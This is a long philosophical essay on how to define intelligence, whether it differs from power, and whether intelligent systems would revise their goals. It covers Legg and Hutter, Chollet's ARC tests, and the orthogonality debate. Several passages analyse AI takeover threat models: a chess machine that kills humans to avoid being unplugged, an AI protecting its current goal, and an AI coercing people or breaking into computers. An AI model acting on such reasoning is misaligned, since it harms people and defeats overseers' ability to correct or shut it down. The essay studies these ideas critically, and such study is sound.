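Block anticipated this reply, which Daniel Dennett had put to him. He answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He also argued that adding a requirement of economy concedes his point, because economy is a fact about the processing inside the machine. The requirement is also ambiguous. It could mean that a system must postpone the explosion in the number of cases long enough to pass the test, which some cleverly compressed table might manage, or that it must avoid the explosion altogether, which human beings may not do.

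The concession means that Yudkowsky's definition is not purely about behaviour. But the ambiguity is a bigger problem for a yes-or-no condition than for a ratio. Yudkowsky doesn't need to decide whether a system postpones the explosion or avoids it, because he can count the resources it uses. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition, so they have to accept that the table would be as intelligent as the person it matches.

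Block's sense of "intelligent" also limits what he proves. He means roughly having thought or reason, and he says explicitly that he does not mean the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. His argument is therefore strong against anyone who infers from a system's success that it thinks, but weaker against a scale meant only to compare what systems can do.

Coelho Mollo avoids Block's machine in a different way, by not offering a strict definition at all. On his account an intelligent system is one whose behaviour often enough has four features:

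- It is general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances.
- It is flexible, so it changes appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain.
- It is goal-directed, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has.
- It is adaptive, so it changes appropriately in light of past experience.

He derives these features from what existing definitions have in common, including those in Legg and Hutter's collection, and he wants an account that favours neither humans nor biology. Like symptoms, the features help researchers identify intelligent systems, and such a method can be useful even if it fails on a physically impossible machine. This seems a fair answer to Block, but it limits what anyone can infer from the features. Just as a patient can have the symptoms without the disease, a system that shows all four features might lack other things that people associate with intelligence,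 such as understanding.

### Clever people who fail

A gifted mathematician might want to finish a thesis and know how, yet read the news every morning instead. Most people would call her intelligent but weak-willed. If intelligence is the ability to bring about outcomes, her weak will seems to make her less intelligent.

A defender can point to the word "ability" in Legg and Hutter's definition. Block similarly distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system would do in response to each input, from a capacity, which is what it would do if its internal state were also right. A paralysed person and somebody pretending to be stupid both keep the capacity to act intelligently. But Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't account for what an agent could do if it were better motivated, so it measures a disposition, although their verbal definition refers to an ability. One could fix this by scoring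 the best a system would do under any motivation, but would then have to say which changes affect only its motivation and which turn it into a different system.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses "intelligence" for the mental abilities that intelligence tests measure, and "rationality" for forming beliefs that fit the evidence and acting to get what one wants. In his terms, the mathematician is intelligent but fails at rationality, and the optimisation definition looks like a definition of rationality. Coelho Mollo separates the two words similarly. He notes that economists and evolutionary biologists often judge rationality by outcomes, as the maximisation of reward or fitness, which is very close to what Legg and Hutter's formula adds up. He is willing to say that Deep Blue chooses its moves rationally within chess, but not that it is intelligent.

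The distinction would matter little in practice if the two abilities always went together. Stanovich and Richard West tested whether they do in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008). Over seven studies, they found that many well-known errors of judgement were essentially uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included sunk-cost reasoning, in which people persist with a bad plan because they have already paid for it, and framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In a further experiment, more able people did avoid some other errors, such as accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable.

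These results may understate the link between intelligence and rationality. The participants were mostly university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and a narrow range makes correlations look smaller. In many of the studies, each student also saw only one version of a problem, and so had no hint that there was an inconsistency to avoid. When Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined many such tasks into one long test, in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), the total score correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, which means the two scores share about half their variance. Intelligent people therefore tend to be more rational, but a person's cognitive ability score is a poor guide to whether they will make a particular mistake.

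### What intelligence tests measure

The scores in these studies come from a tradition that began with correlations between test results, not with goals. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on number puzzles and tests of spatial reasoning. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman proposed that a single hidden factor explains this pattern. He called it g, for general intelligence. Psychologists infer g by giving many people many tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to examine how the scores rise and fall together.

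g is inferred from correlations between test scores, so it is a different kind of quantity from goal achievement. If everybody's score on every test rose by ten points, people would be solving more problems, but the correlations and g would stay the same. A researcher could not extract a g factor from a thousand identical copies of a brilliant machine, however much they could do, because they would all get the same scores.

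Psychologists also disagree about what g is. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the main criticisms. One is that factor analysis shows only that a common cause could explain the correlations between test scores, and other causal structures could produce the same correlations. Another is that there is no independent standard for checking whether the tests measure intelligence, a worry that goes back to Edwin Boring's remark in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. A psychologist can avoid both criticisms by treating g only as shorthand for the correlations, but then g cannot explain why anyone succeeds at anything.

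Evidence about one construct therefore does not automatically carry over to the other. A person's high score on a few tests is evidence of ability on many others because researchers have measured those correlations in people. A machine that gets the same score may not have the same pattern of abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers who look for a g factor in AI systems' test results inherit both the doubts about factor analysis and earlier psychologists' judgements about which human abilities count.

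### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, thinks skill is a poor measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or building the answer into the program, so its skill reveals little about how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, likewise defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

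Roughly, Chollet's formula scores a system on each task in some range by the level of skill it reaches and how far the task goes beyond anything it has already met, divided by the prior knowledge it started with plus the experience it needed. It then averages these scores, giving more weight to tasks that matter more. If two programs learn a new card game equally well from the same starting knowledge, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million, they have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

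The optimisation definition already accounts for part of this objection. Legg and Hutter count the reward that an agent collects while it is still learning, so slow learners score lower. But they don't penalise prior knowledge, so an agent that begins with the answers gets full credit for them. Yudkowsky's suggestion of dividing a system's optimisation power by the earlier optimisation that went into it is much closer to Chollet's view. The objection therefore applies mainly to Legg and Hutter and to the short version of the definition in the 2025 book, which does not mention the resources a system uses.

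Chollet's account of intelligence may also be incomplete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. A retired judge who learns slowly may still reason superbly about the law, but Chollet's measure does not count existing skill.

The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on basic knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as the idea of an object, so that training on facts would not help much. Machines have still become much better at them. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the first version in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's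 *Claude Opus 5*. On the harder second version, the best entry in the 2025 competition reached only 24 percent, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Accuracy alone also does not measure efficiency, which is what Chollet cares about. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

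The third version of the ARC-AGI test includes efficiency in the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that places a system in interactive environments it has never seen and counts the actions it takes to solve each one. To beat the test, a system has to match or exceed human efficiency on average across the private environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was below 1 percent. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

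The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider and which ARC Prize treats as the fair basis for comparison. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the record of events it can consult as it works. The gap is not evidence of progress, since both results came out on the same day.

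Which score better reflects the system's intelligence depends on what counts as the system. Someone who wants to know what GPT-6 Astra can bring about should include the best available harness, because a user would. For Chollet's purpose, the added features are arguably part of the learner if they are a general form of memory, but if they carry knowledge suited to these particular environments, his formula would count that as prior knowledge.

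Even a perfect score would not establish that a system meets the definition. *ARC-AGI-3* reduces all resources to a single count of actions, so a developer can spend enormous amounts on training data and computing without hurting the score, as long as the finished model takes few actions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the possibility that the ARC-AGI series measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

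### Choosing which outcomes count

Every account so far has needed somebody to choose tasks, and that choice can determine whether a system counts as intelligent. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to walk into an average American home and make coffee. A trading program with no body might pass Suleyman's test and fail Wozniak's, and a good household robot might do the reverse.

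Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who collect these examples, argue that there is no neutral choice because intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that, like "healthy", both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly calling it good in some way, and people with different values will disagree about what is good. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers, argued that language models already had the most important parts of AGI, while acknowledging that the models were weak at arithmetic. Others thought arithmetic and logical reasoning were essential, so the two sides could agree about what the models did and still disagree about which abilities mattered.

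Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not consider this a flaw. They want people to state their values openly, and they object when a definition presents a political choice as a technical one. Some of the choices they discuss are about whether intelligence should include judging one's own goals.

The optimisation definition is in one respect less exposed to this objection than the economic ones, because Yudkowsky ranks outcomes by the system's own preferences. An observer can therefore call a machine a powerful optimiser while thinking its goal worthless. Deciding which domains to include under "many domains", and how much each should count, still requires a value judgement. But the results on the chosen tasks can still be facts. Whether a program beats professional poker players, for example, does not depend on whether poker matters.

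The choice is also easier to defend when the assessor has a definite question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the best standard for assessing risk isn't necessarily the best one for measuring progress. Someone who asks whether a machine could take control of a power grid has a reason to test whether it can break into computers and to ignore whether it can make coffee. That reason supports a claim about a particular danger, but it doesn't show that intelligence is the ability to break into computers.

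### When a stipulation misleads

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer nearly all of these objections by repeating that their definition is a stipulation. This is their strongest reply, and it is correct, though limited, because neither Block's machine nor the weak-willed mathematician can make a stipulated definition false. Similarly, a porter who gets tired holding a heavy suitcase still does not refute the physicist's definition of "work" as force multiplied by distance.

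Stipulating that "intelligence" means optimisation power tells us nothing about the world. Physicists can define "work" so that a porter does none on a bag he carries across level ground, as long as they don't conclude that he has no reason to be tired. Redefining "intelligence" is riskier because its ordinary meaning is so rich, and readers who accept a definition based on results will probably still read the rest of that meaning into the word. In an example from Block, a man plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn this stop thinking him a genius, although his results are unchanged, so the ordinary word already includes something about how a person gets results.

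Whether a stipulation has misled anyone depends on whether later claims borrow the ordinary meaning. One can check by replacing the word with its definition each time it appears. Take this argument:

1. AI systems are becoming more intelligent every year, as their test scores show.
2. A more intelligent system is better at steering the world towards its goals.
3. So AI systems are becoming better at steering the world towards their goals.

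If "intelligent" means good at reaching outcomes, the second step is true by definition, but the first step needs evidence that systems are getting better at reaching outcomes in the world at large. Scores on grid puzzles or exam questions are at best indirect evidence of that. If "intelligent" means good at tests, the scores support the first step, but the second becomes an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. The argument seems to need no further evidence only because the word changes meaning between the two steps. It also assumes that the systems have goals of their own, which does not follow from either meaning.

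Substituting the definition for the word "intelligent" also reveals mistakes in critics' arguments. A critic might say that a really intelligent machine would understand what its designers meant and would therefore do it. After the substitution, the claim is that a machine very good at reaching outcomes would do what its designers meant, which does not follow from its being good at reaching outcomes. Comparisons with human history need the same check, because people who credit human intelligence with our control of the planet may be including wealth, institutions and authority among its effects.

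Some definitions drift in this way even when their authors try to avoid it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examine *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. *Levels of AGI* begins by seeking only a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but later rejects Suleyman's money-making test partly because it might introduce alignment risks, meaning risks that a system will pursue something other than what people want. That may be a good reason not to run the test, but it is no reason to think that a machine that passed it would lack general intelligence.

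## Does success in the world come from a mind's abilities or from its resources and position?

A common argument about advanced AI is that humans decide the fate of lions and chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than us would decide our fate. The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks this argument conflates two meanings of intelligence. One is a set of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, learning and remembering. The other is the general ability to achieve goals, which is the meaning used in the optimisation definition. Showing that a machine has better cognitive abilities than people therefore doesn't show that it will achieve its goals more often.

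### Lions, brains and tools

Vinding's *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) disputes the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He replies that a competent head without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. Humans also walk upright, speak and have precise hands, and their brains can absorb culture. Over many generations, this combination produced tools that protect us from lions mostly by removing the need to go near them. He considers the brain necessary for what people achieve but insufficient for nearly all purposes.

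Vinding accepts that differences in IQ matter in many contexts, but he objects to treating IQ as a measure of all cognitive ability, and cognitive ability as the source of everything else. John von Neumann was a mathematical genius, but he reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union immediately, and Vinding doubts that putting him in charge would have been a good way to take over the world.

He compares intelligence to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), a single number that predicts a great deal although many different things contribute to it. He writes that nobody expects GDP to explode once it passes some level. But world output grew much faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, which makes the analogy less reassuring. The analogy still supports his view that such growth happens through many specialised steps, with better materials leading to more energy, more energy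 to more knowledge, and so on.

The claim about lions comes from an exchange between the researchers Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, which Baumann published as *Tool use and intelligence*. Baumann suggests calling innate cognitive ability "intelligence" and goal achievement "power". Gloor's main reply is that a lion couldn't use human tools if it had them, and that chimpanzees would make little progress even if a whole society were devoted to educating them. He thinks tools amplify intelligence. A superintelligent machine in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity before it achieved anything, but the same machine could achieve far more today.

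Gloor's examples fit Vinding's picture better than either of them seems to think. An invented case shows how. Suppose two planners attempt the same difficult project, with these chances of success:

| | Few tools | Many tools |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker planner | 1% | 10% |
| Stronger planner | 2% | 60% |

Better planning adds one percentage point when tools are few and fifty when they are many. Planning therefore matters enormously in a world full of tools, as Gloor says, but nobody can say how much of the 60 percent comes from planning and how much from tools, because each makes the other more effective. The claim that humans rule the Earth because of their brains has the same problem.

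### A billion dollars

A forum post, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, gives a counterexample to Legg and Hutter's verbal definition. If somebody gave you a billion dollars, you could achieve far more of your goals in a wide range of environments, but you would not be any more intelligent unless you spent some of the money on learning. Physical strength, charisma and friends in government raise similar doubts.

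One commenter replies that the formula correctly leaves your universal intelligence unchanged when you are given a billion dollars. The money is part of the environment and not of the agent, which in the formula is only a rule for choosing actions. The sum includes environments in which the agent starts rich and environments in which it starts poor, and every agent is tested in all of them.

The post's author answers that the verbal definition requires success in only "a wide range" of environments. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, between 1900 and 2020. Knowing when each American president was born and died helps in far fewer situations, yet factual knowledge usually counts as part of intelligence, so breadth alone doesn't separate intelligence from wealth. Charisma and strength also seem to belong to the person and not to the surroundings. The commenter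 grants that an algorithm might have social skills, but insists that it can't be physically strong, because strength is a property of the body it controls. They end close to agreement. The formula excludes wealth because it assumes a sharp boundary between agent and environment, and the one-sentence definition doesn't mention that boundary.

The danger argument is about the actual world, where each agent has a particular starting position. Part of the commenter's reply still works there. We can find out what a mind contributes by putting different minds in the same position and comparing the results. If both rivals have a billion dollars, the money doesn't explain why one does better. But the winner may depend on the position. A shy mathematician might run a laboratory better than a gifted salesman but run a political party worse. Real competitors also start from different positions, so a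 comparison that removes those differences does not predict who will win.

Money is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose the same person could reach a one-in-1,024 outcome with $1,000 and a one-in-a-million outcome with $1 billion, measured against the same baseline. The optimisation power doubles, from 10 bits to about 20, although the mind is the same. Dividing by resources overcorrects for this if dollars are the resource. The person gets twice the bits for a million times the money, so the intelligence score falls by a factor of 500,000, when becoming rich should not lower it at all. One could instead count money in the baseline rather than the resources, but that again requires deciding where the agent ends.

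Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, conclude that intelligence is not a quantity inside the agent. They take it to be the disposition to perform tasks successfully. Because an agent's performance generally changes with its context, they argue, this disposition belongs to the agent and its context together, and the context can include other agents, language and technology. This does not seem to be enough reason to stop comparing agents, since we can compare them in the same context, just as we can race two cars on the same road. But it is a good reason not to assume that an agent's performance in one context predicts its performance in another.

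The forum post proposes a different distinction, in which intelligence helps an agent both choose plans that are good by its own values and carry them out, while wealth and charisma mostly help with carrying them out. Somebody with good intentions and a counterproductive plan might drop the plan after learning more, but a billion dollars would only help them pursue it faster. A machine with a misspecified goal would use better planning to serve that goal, so the distinction offers its designers no protection.

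### Authority and the top of the distribution

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person raised a version of this objection, asking whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

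If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel suggests that extreme power might correlate even more weakly with this skill than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. A president's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. AI companies are training their systems to be good at particular valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that this kind of skill brings much power. He does not deny that a machine could seek power or have a politician's skills and drives.

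Patel's readers object that looking at the most powerful people is a poor way to find the causes of power. One asks whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence could contribute strongly to power even if charisma, ambition and tolerance for risk also matter.

Ability could be strongly correlated with power even though physicists don't run the world. Suppose that both follow bell curves and that the correlation between them is 0.5, which most social scientists would call large. A person whose power is five standard deviations above the mean (roughly one in 3.5 million) will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in ability (about one in 160). In a population of eight billion, some 50 million people would be at least that able, and nearly all of them would have much less power.

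The same calculation, run from ability to power, partly supports Patel. A person five standard deviations above the mean in ability would on average be only 2.5 above it in power, which is influential but far from supreme. A machine may not follow this pattern, because the figures describe a population in which ability, ambition and social position vary separately. A developer can build a system with several of these traits at once and run thousands of copies of it.

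The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) gives Patel another answer. It argues that powerful people can't do much to raise their own intelligence, so they hire the physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, and a ruler's position partly lets them command other people's intelligence. This preserves a link between intelligence and power, but the link depends on a payroll and a chain of command, which are the institutions Patel was pointing to.

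### Individuals and nations

Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, whereas national average IQ correlates strongly with national outcomes. Patel reports that Jones attributes this to spillover effects of intelligence, with more intelligent societies saving more, cooperating more and being able to organise projects as complex as making semiconductors. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire.

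Patel gives no figures for either correlation, and the difference between them is weaker evidence for spillovers than it seems. If income depended only on a person's own ability and a lot of individual luck, luck would hide most of the effect of ability among individuals. In national averages, good and bad luck would largely cancel out, so average ability and average income would correlate strongly even though nobody's ability had helped anyone else. Spillovers may well exist, but the difference between the two correlations is not enough to show that they do.

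Some of the national correlation could also be an effect of wealth on IQ, since wealthier countries can afford better food and schooling, and Gloor mentions that better nutrition has raised IQs. Income is an imperfect measure of influence, too. Trevithick's income very poorly reflected how much he changed the world, though most of the change served other people's goals.

These comparisons also involve only humans, nearly all of whom have bodies, legal standing and a lifetime of dealing with other people. We can't tell from them how much ability would achieve without those advantages, or what would happen if ability rose well beyond the human range. They are evidence against any simple rule for converting test scores into power, but they leave the question mostly open for machines.

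### Replacing intelligence with power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would analyse the effects of AI without the concept of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they replace it with two concepts, capability and power, according to a summary that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and think it is what is at stake. They believe that people are powerful because of their tools, and that AI is one more tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

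Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the core of their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that an improvement in AI capability affects society through a long causal chain of products, users, organisations and laws. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

They also think machines could far outperform people at only a few real tasks. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes tasks limited by people's computing speed, such as chess, from tasks limited intrinsically, such as writing, or by a lack of knowledge, such as medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. In the essay, he and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events,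 or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Some tasks do have a low ceiling, and *The Power of Intelligence* uses chaos theory to identify them. In a chaotic system, forecast errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten days. No amount of intelligence changes that rate. It is much harder to show that elections or arguments have a ceiling of this kind, let alone that people are already close to it.

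Scott Alexander wrote the main reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It predicts that AI will enter recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, with AI systems building better AI systems until they can do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor rule out. Alexander also argues that evolution on the African savannah never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the limit of forecasting ability.

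Narayanan and Kapoor reply that by human ability they always meant the ability of people aided by polling data, training and software, and that better AI will improve this ability further. They do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles outside the system would remain. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

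Which side is more convincing depends on what the outside obstacles are. A clinical trial that needs to observe its patients for five years will take five years however clever its designers are. A password, a spending limit or a suspicious official is also outside the system, but someone with enough skill may get past it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for obstacles like the trial but much less so for those like the password, which matter most for security.

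*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that when AI is compared with people using AI, the result is built in, because any improvement in the machine also improves the team that includes it. Kasparov promoted contests between human-computer teams after losing to Deep Blue, and argued for years that such teams could beat the strongest computer alone. The essay claims that by about 2013 the human contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the human can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but reply that few tasks resemble chess. The essay counters with protein structure prediction, where it says human methods stalled at about 40 percent accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. It also regards the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false.

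The comparison also has a weakness for questions about danger, because it counts a person who approves whatever the machine recommends as a person acting with the help of AI. That team may be very powerful, but its power does not show that the human is in control.

### Access, permission and danger

If power depends on tools and position, then the harm a system can do depends heavily on what people connect it to and allow it to do. In the invented example of the two planners, the stronger planner's chance of success falls from 60 percent to 2 percent when it loses its tools, which is a fifth of the weaker planner's chance with them. A mediocre system that controls a hospital's drug orders could therefore be more dangerous than a brilliant one connected to nothing. If the hospital system's designers rewarded it for reducing waste, it might order too little medicine, even without a plan for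 world domination.

Narayanan and Kapoor find this encouraging. In their view, the risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many opportunities to control those risks. They think people can keep AI under control without first getting its goals right, and they say this doesn't seem particularly hard.

That optimism depends on people withholding access, but they have strong commercial reasons to grant it, because an assistant that can spend money and send messages is more useful than one that can't. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". AI systems would then acquire power through contracts and delegation, much as managers do, and no single machine would have to outwit humanity.

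Ability can also help an agent gain access. Baumann, who is sceptical of a single scale of intelligence, still thinks there is a decent probability that a smarter-than-human AI would achieve dominance, partly because it might coerce people into doing what it could not do itself. It might also hire them, or break into computers, as AI agents have already done during tests. A stronger planner may therefore be able to move itself from the left column of the planner table to the right. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this happening often enough to matter, but doesn't require intelligence and power to be the same thing. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power.

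Gloor and Vinding disagree about whether technological progress makes a takeover more likely. Gloor thinks it does, because a more advanced society has more tools within a machine's reach. Vinding replies that everyone else in such a society would also be more capable, that the machine would have more technology to master before it could win, and that people would know more about the risks. Gloor's argument holds only if nobody has protected the tools. On both views, the outcome therefore depends on how quickly people secure their systems compared with how quickly they connect them.

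Patel's point about cooperation can also support either side. If human power comes from getting many people to work together, machines may have an advantage, because a single AI can copy itself and share what it has learned. One of his readers argues that this already makes an AI a collective, and that AIs will face far fewer barriers communicating with each other than with people. A thousand cooperating copies would still lack the public consent that makes a government legitimate, and they would need something like it to run a country, though not to disable its power grid.

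## Does intelligence include judging and revising one's own goals?

Greater intelligence might change what a system's goal is, whereas money, tools and authority affect only how far the system gets towards it. People sometimes give up an ambition after thinking about it, and a highly intelligent machine that did the same might drop a misspecified goal before doing much harm. The optimisation definition leaves out this possibility because both of its formal versions take the goal as given.

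### Two meanings of "intelligence" in one argument

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this omission breaks the standard argument for danger. They reduce that argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They call this the singularity claim.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This is the orthogonality thesis.
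3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk, which here means that it could lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, which covers the full range of human cognitive abilities, including reflection on goals. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is presumably one of them. But in the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at working out means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence and stress that it involves no reflection on the goal.

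They argue that the conclusion does not follow, because the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. They add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence would not help, because the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of that part, while the singularity claim is about general intelligence as a whole.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. A defender of the thesis would have to say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect on them but never revise them, or that they would revise them but not act on the result. Müller and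 Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect on a goal, revise it and act accordingly.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful instead. AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human, so it is very good at finding means to a given goal, but it poses no threat because it has no information about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask how such a program could ever take account of anything beyond its 8 × 8 board.

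The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a computer instructed to maximise its chess performance. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and it might even conclude that killing all humans was the safest way to keep playing. Müller and Cannon reply that this machine, unlike ordinary chess programs, can step outside the frame of a task and reconsider what is relevant. People do this too. An adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can step back far enough to consider its power supply would not also question whether winning matters.

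Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved Go program. For AlphaGo+++ to be dangerous in the way the argument claims, it must be able to think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly cannot think that stabbing its opponent would hurt her, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

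Müller and Cannon also discuss two assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would mean a machine could learn nothing by reflecting on its goals. They object that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this assumption. The other is that a machine might see that its goal was wrong and still have no motivation to act differently, as a weak-willed person does. This would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, but they doubt that moral insight can exist without motivation, and they ask whether a machine with no motivation at all would be dangerous.

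They still think highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they allow that somebody may yet find a sound argument for existential risk.

### How a chess program could see past the board

AlphaZero does not account for its power supply because its model of the world contains only the game, and searching more moves ahead would not change that. A planner whose model included electricity, buildings and people could infer that it cannot win if its computer is unplugged, much as a chess program can calculate that losing its queen makes winning harder. The planner would need a broader model to do this, but it would not need to judge whether winning was worthwhile.

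Müller and Cannon's "frame" therefore seems to cover two abilities, considering more means to a goal and judging the goal by other standards. Their examples mostly illustrate the first. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war. Asking whether her side ought to win would be quite different. The adult who loses to the child does bring in another standard, but presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began. In neither case has intelligence produced a new final goal, one pursued for its own sake.

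The two abilities may still be hard to separate in practice. Müller and Cannon point out that superhuman planning seems to require understanding other agents, including their ethical reflections. A machine trying to persuade an official to do it a favour, for example, would do better if it knew what the official would be ashamed of. Such a machine could readily understand moral ideas, although it might use them only to predict people.

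### Judging a goal by the goal one already has

The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote the most detailed reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He denies that instrumental and general intelligence are two separate kinds that could be confused. He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental.

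He then goes through four things a defender of the orthogonality thesis might say. A superintelligent machine could certainly reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any kind of thinking that people can. It would also act on any revision, since in AI theory a system's goal is what it acts towards. Häggström is unsure how often the machine would reflect on its final goal, and suspects that this depends on its design. His argument depends on the claim that the machine would rarely or never revise that goal, however much it reflected.

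Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Because it has not yet switched goals, it would compare the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. In most situations, it would therefore keep its present goal. For the same reason, Omohundro and Bostrom counted protecting one's present goal as a case of instrumental convergence.

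Häggström answers the AlphaGo+++ example by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. A proposition is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every moral proposition on Müller and Cannon's list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider it. Whether it is strongly accessible depends on whether it is true, since a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

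One proposition on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For a machine that values only winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everybody would leave the number of wins unchanged, it has zero utility, so the machine is right to reject the proposition. "Negative utility" could instead refer to something independent of the machine's goal, such as the world's total pleasure minus its suffering. The machine could then work out that killing everybody would reduce this total, but it would have no reason to care, because its goal is about Go.

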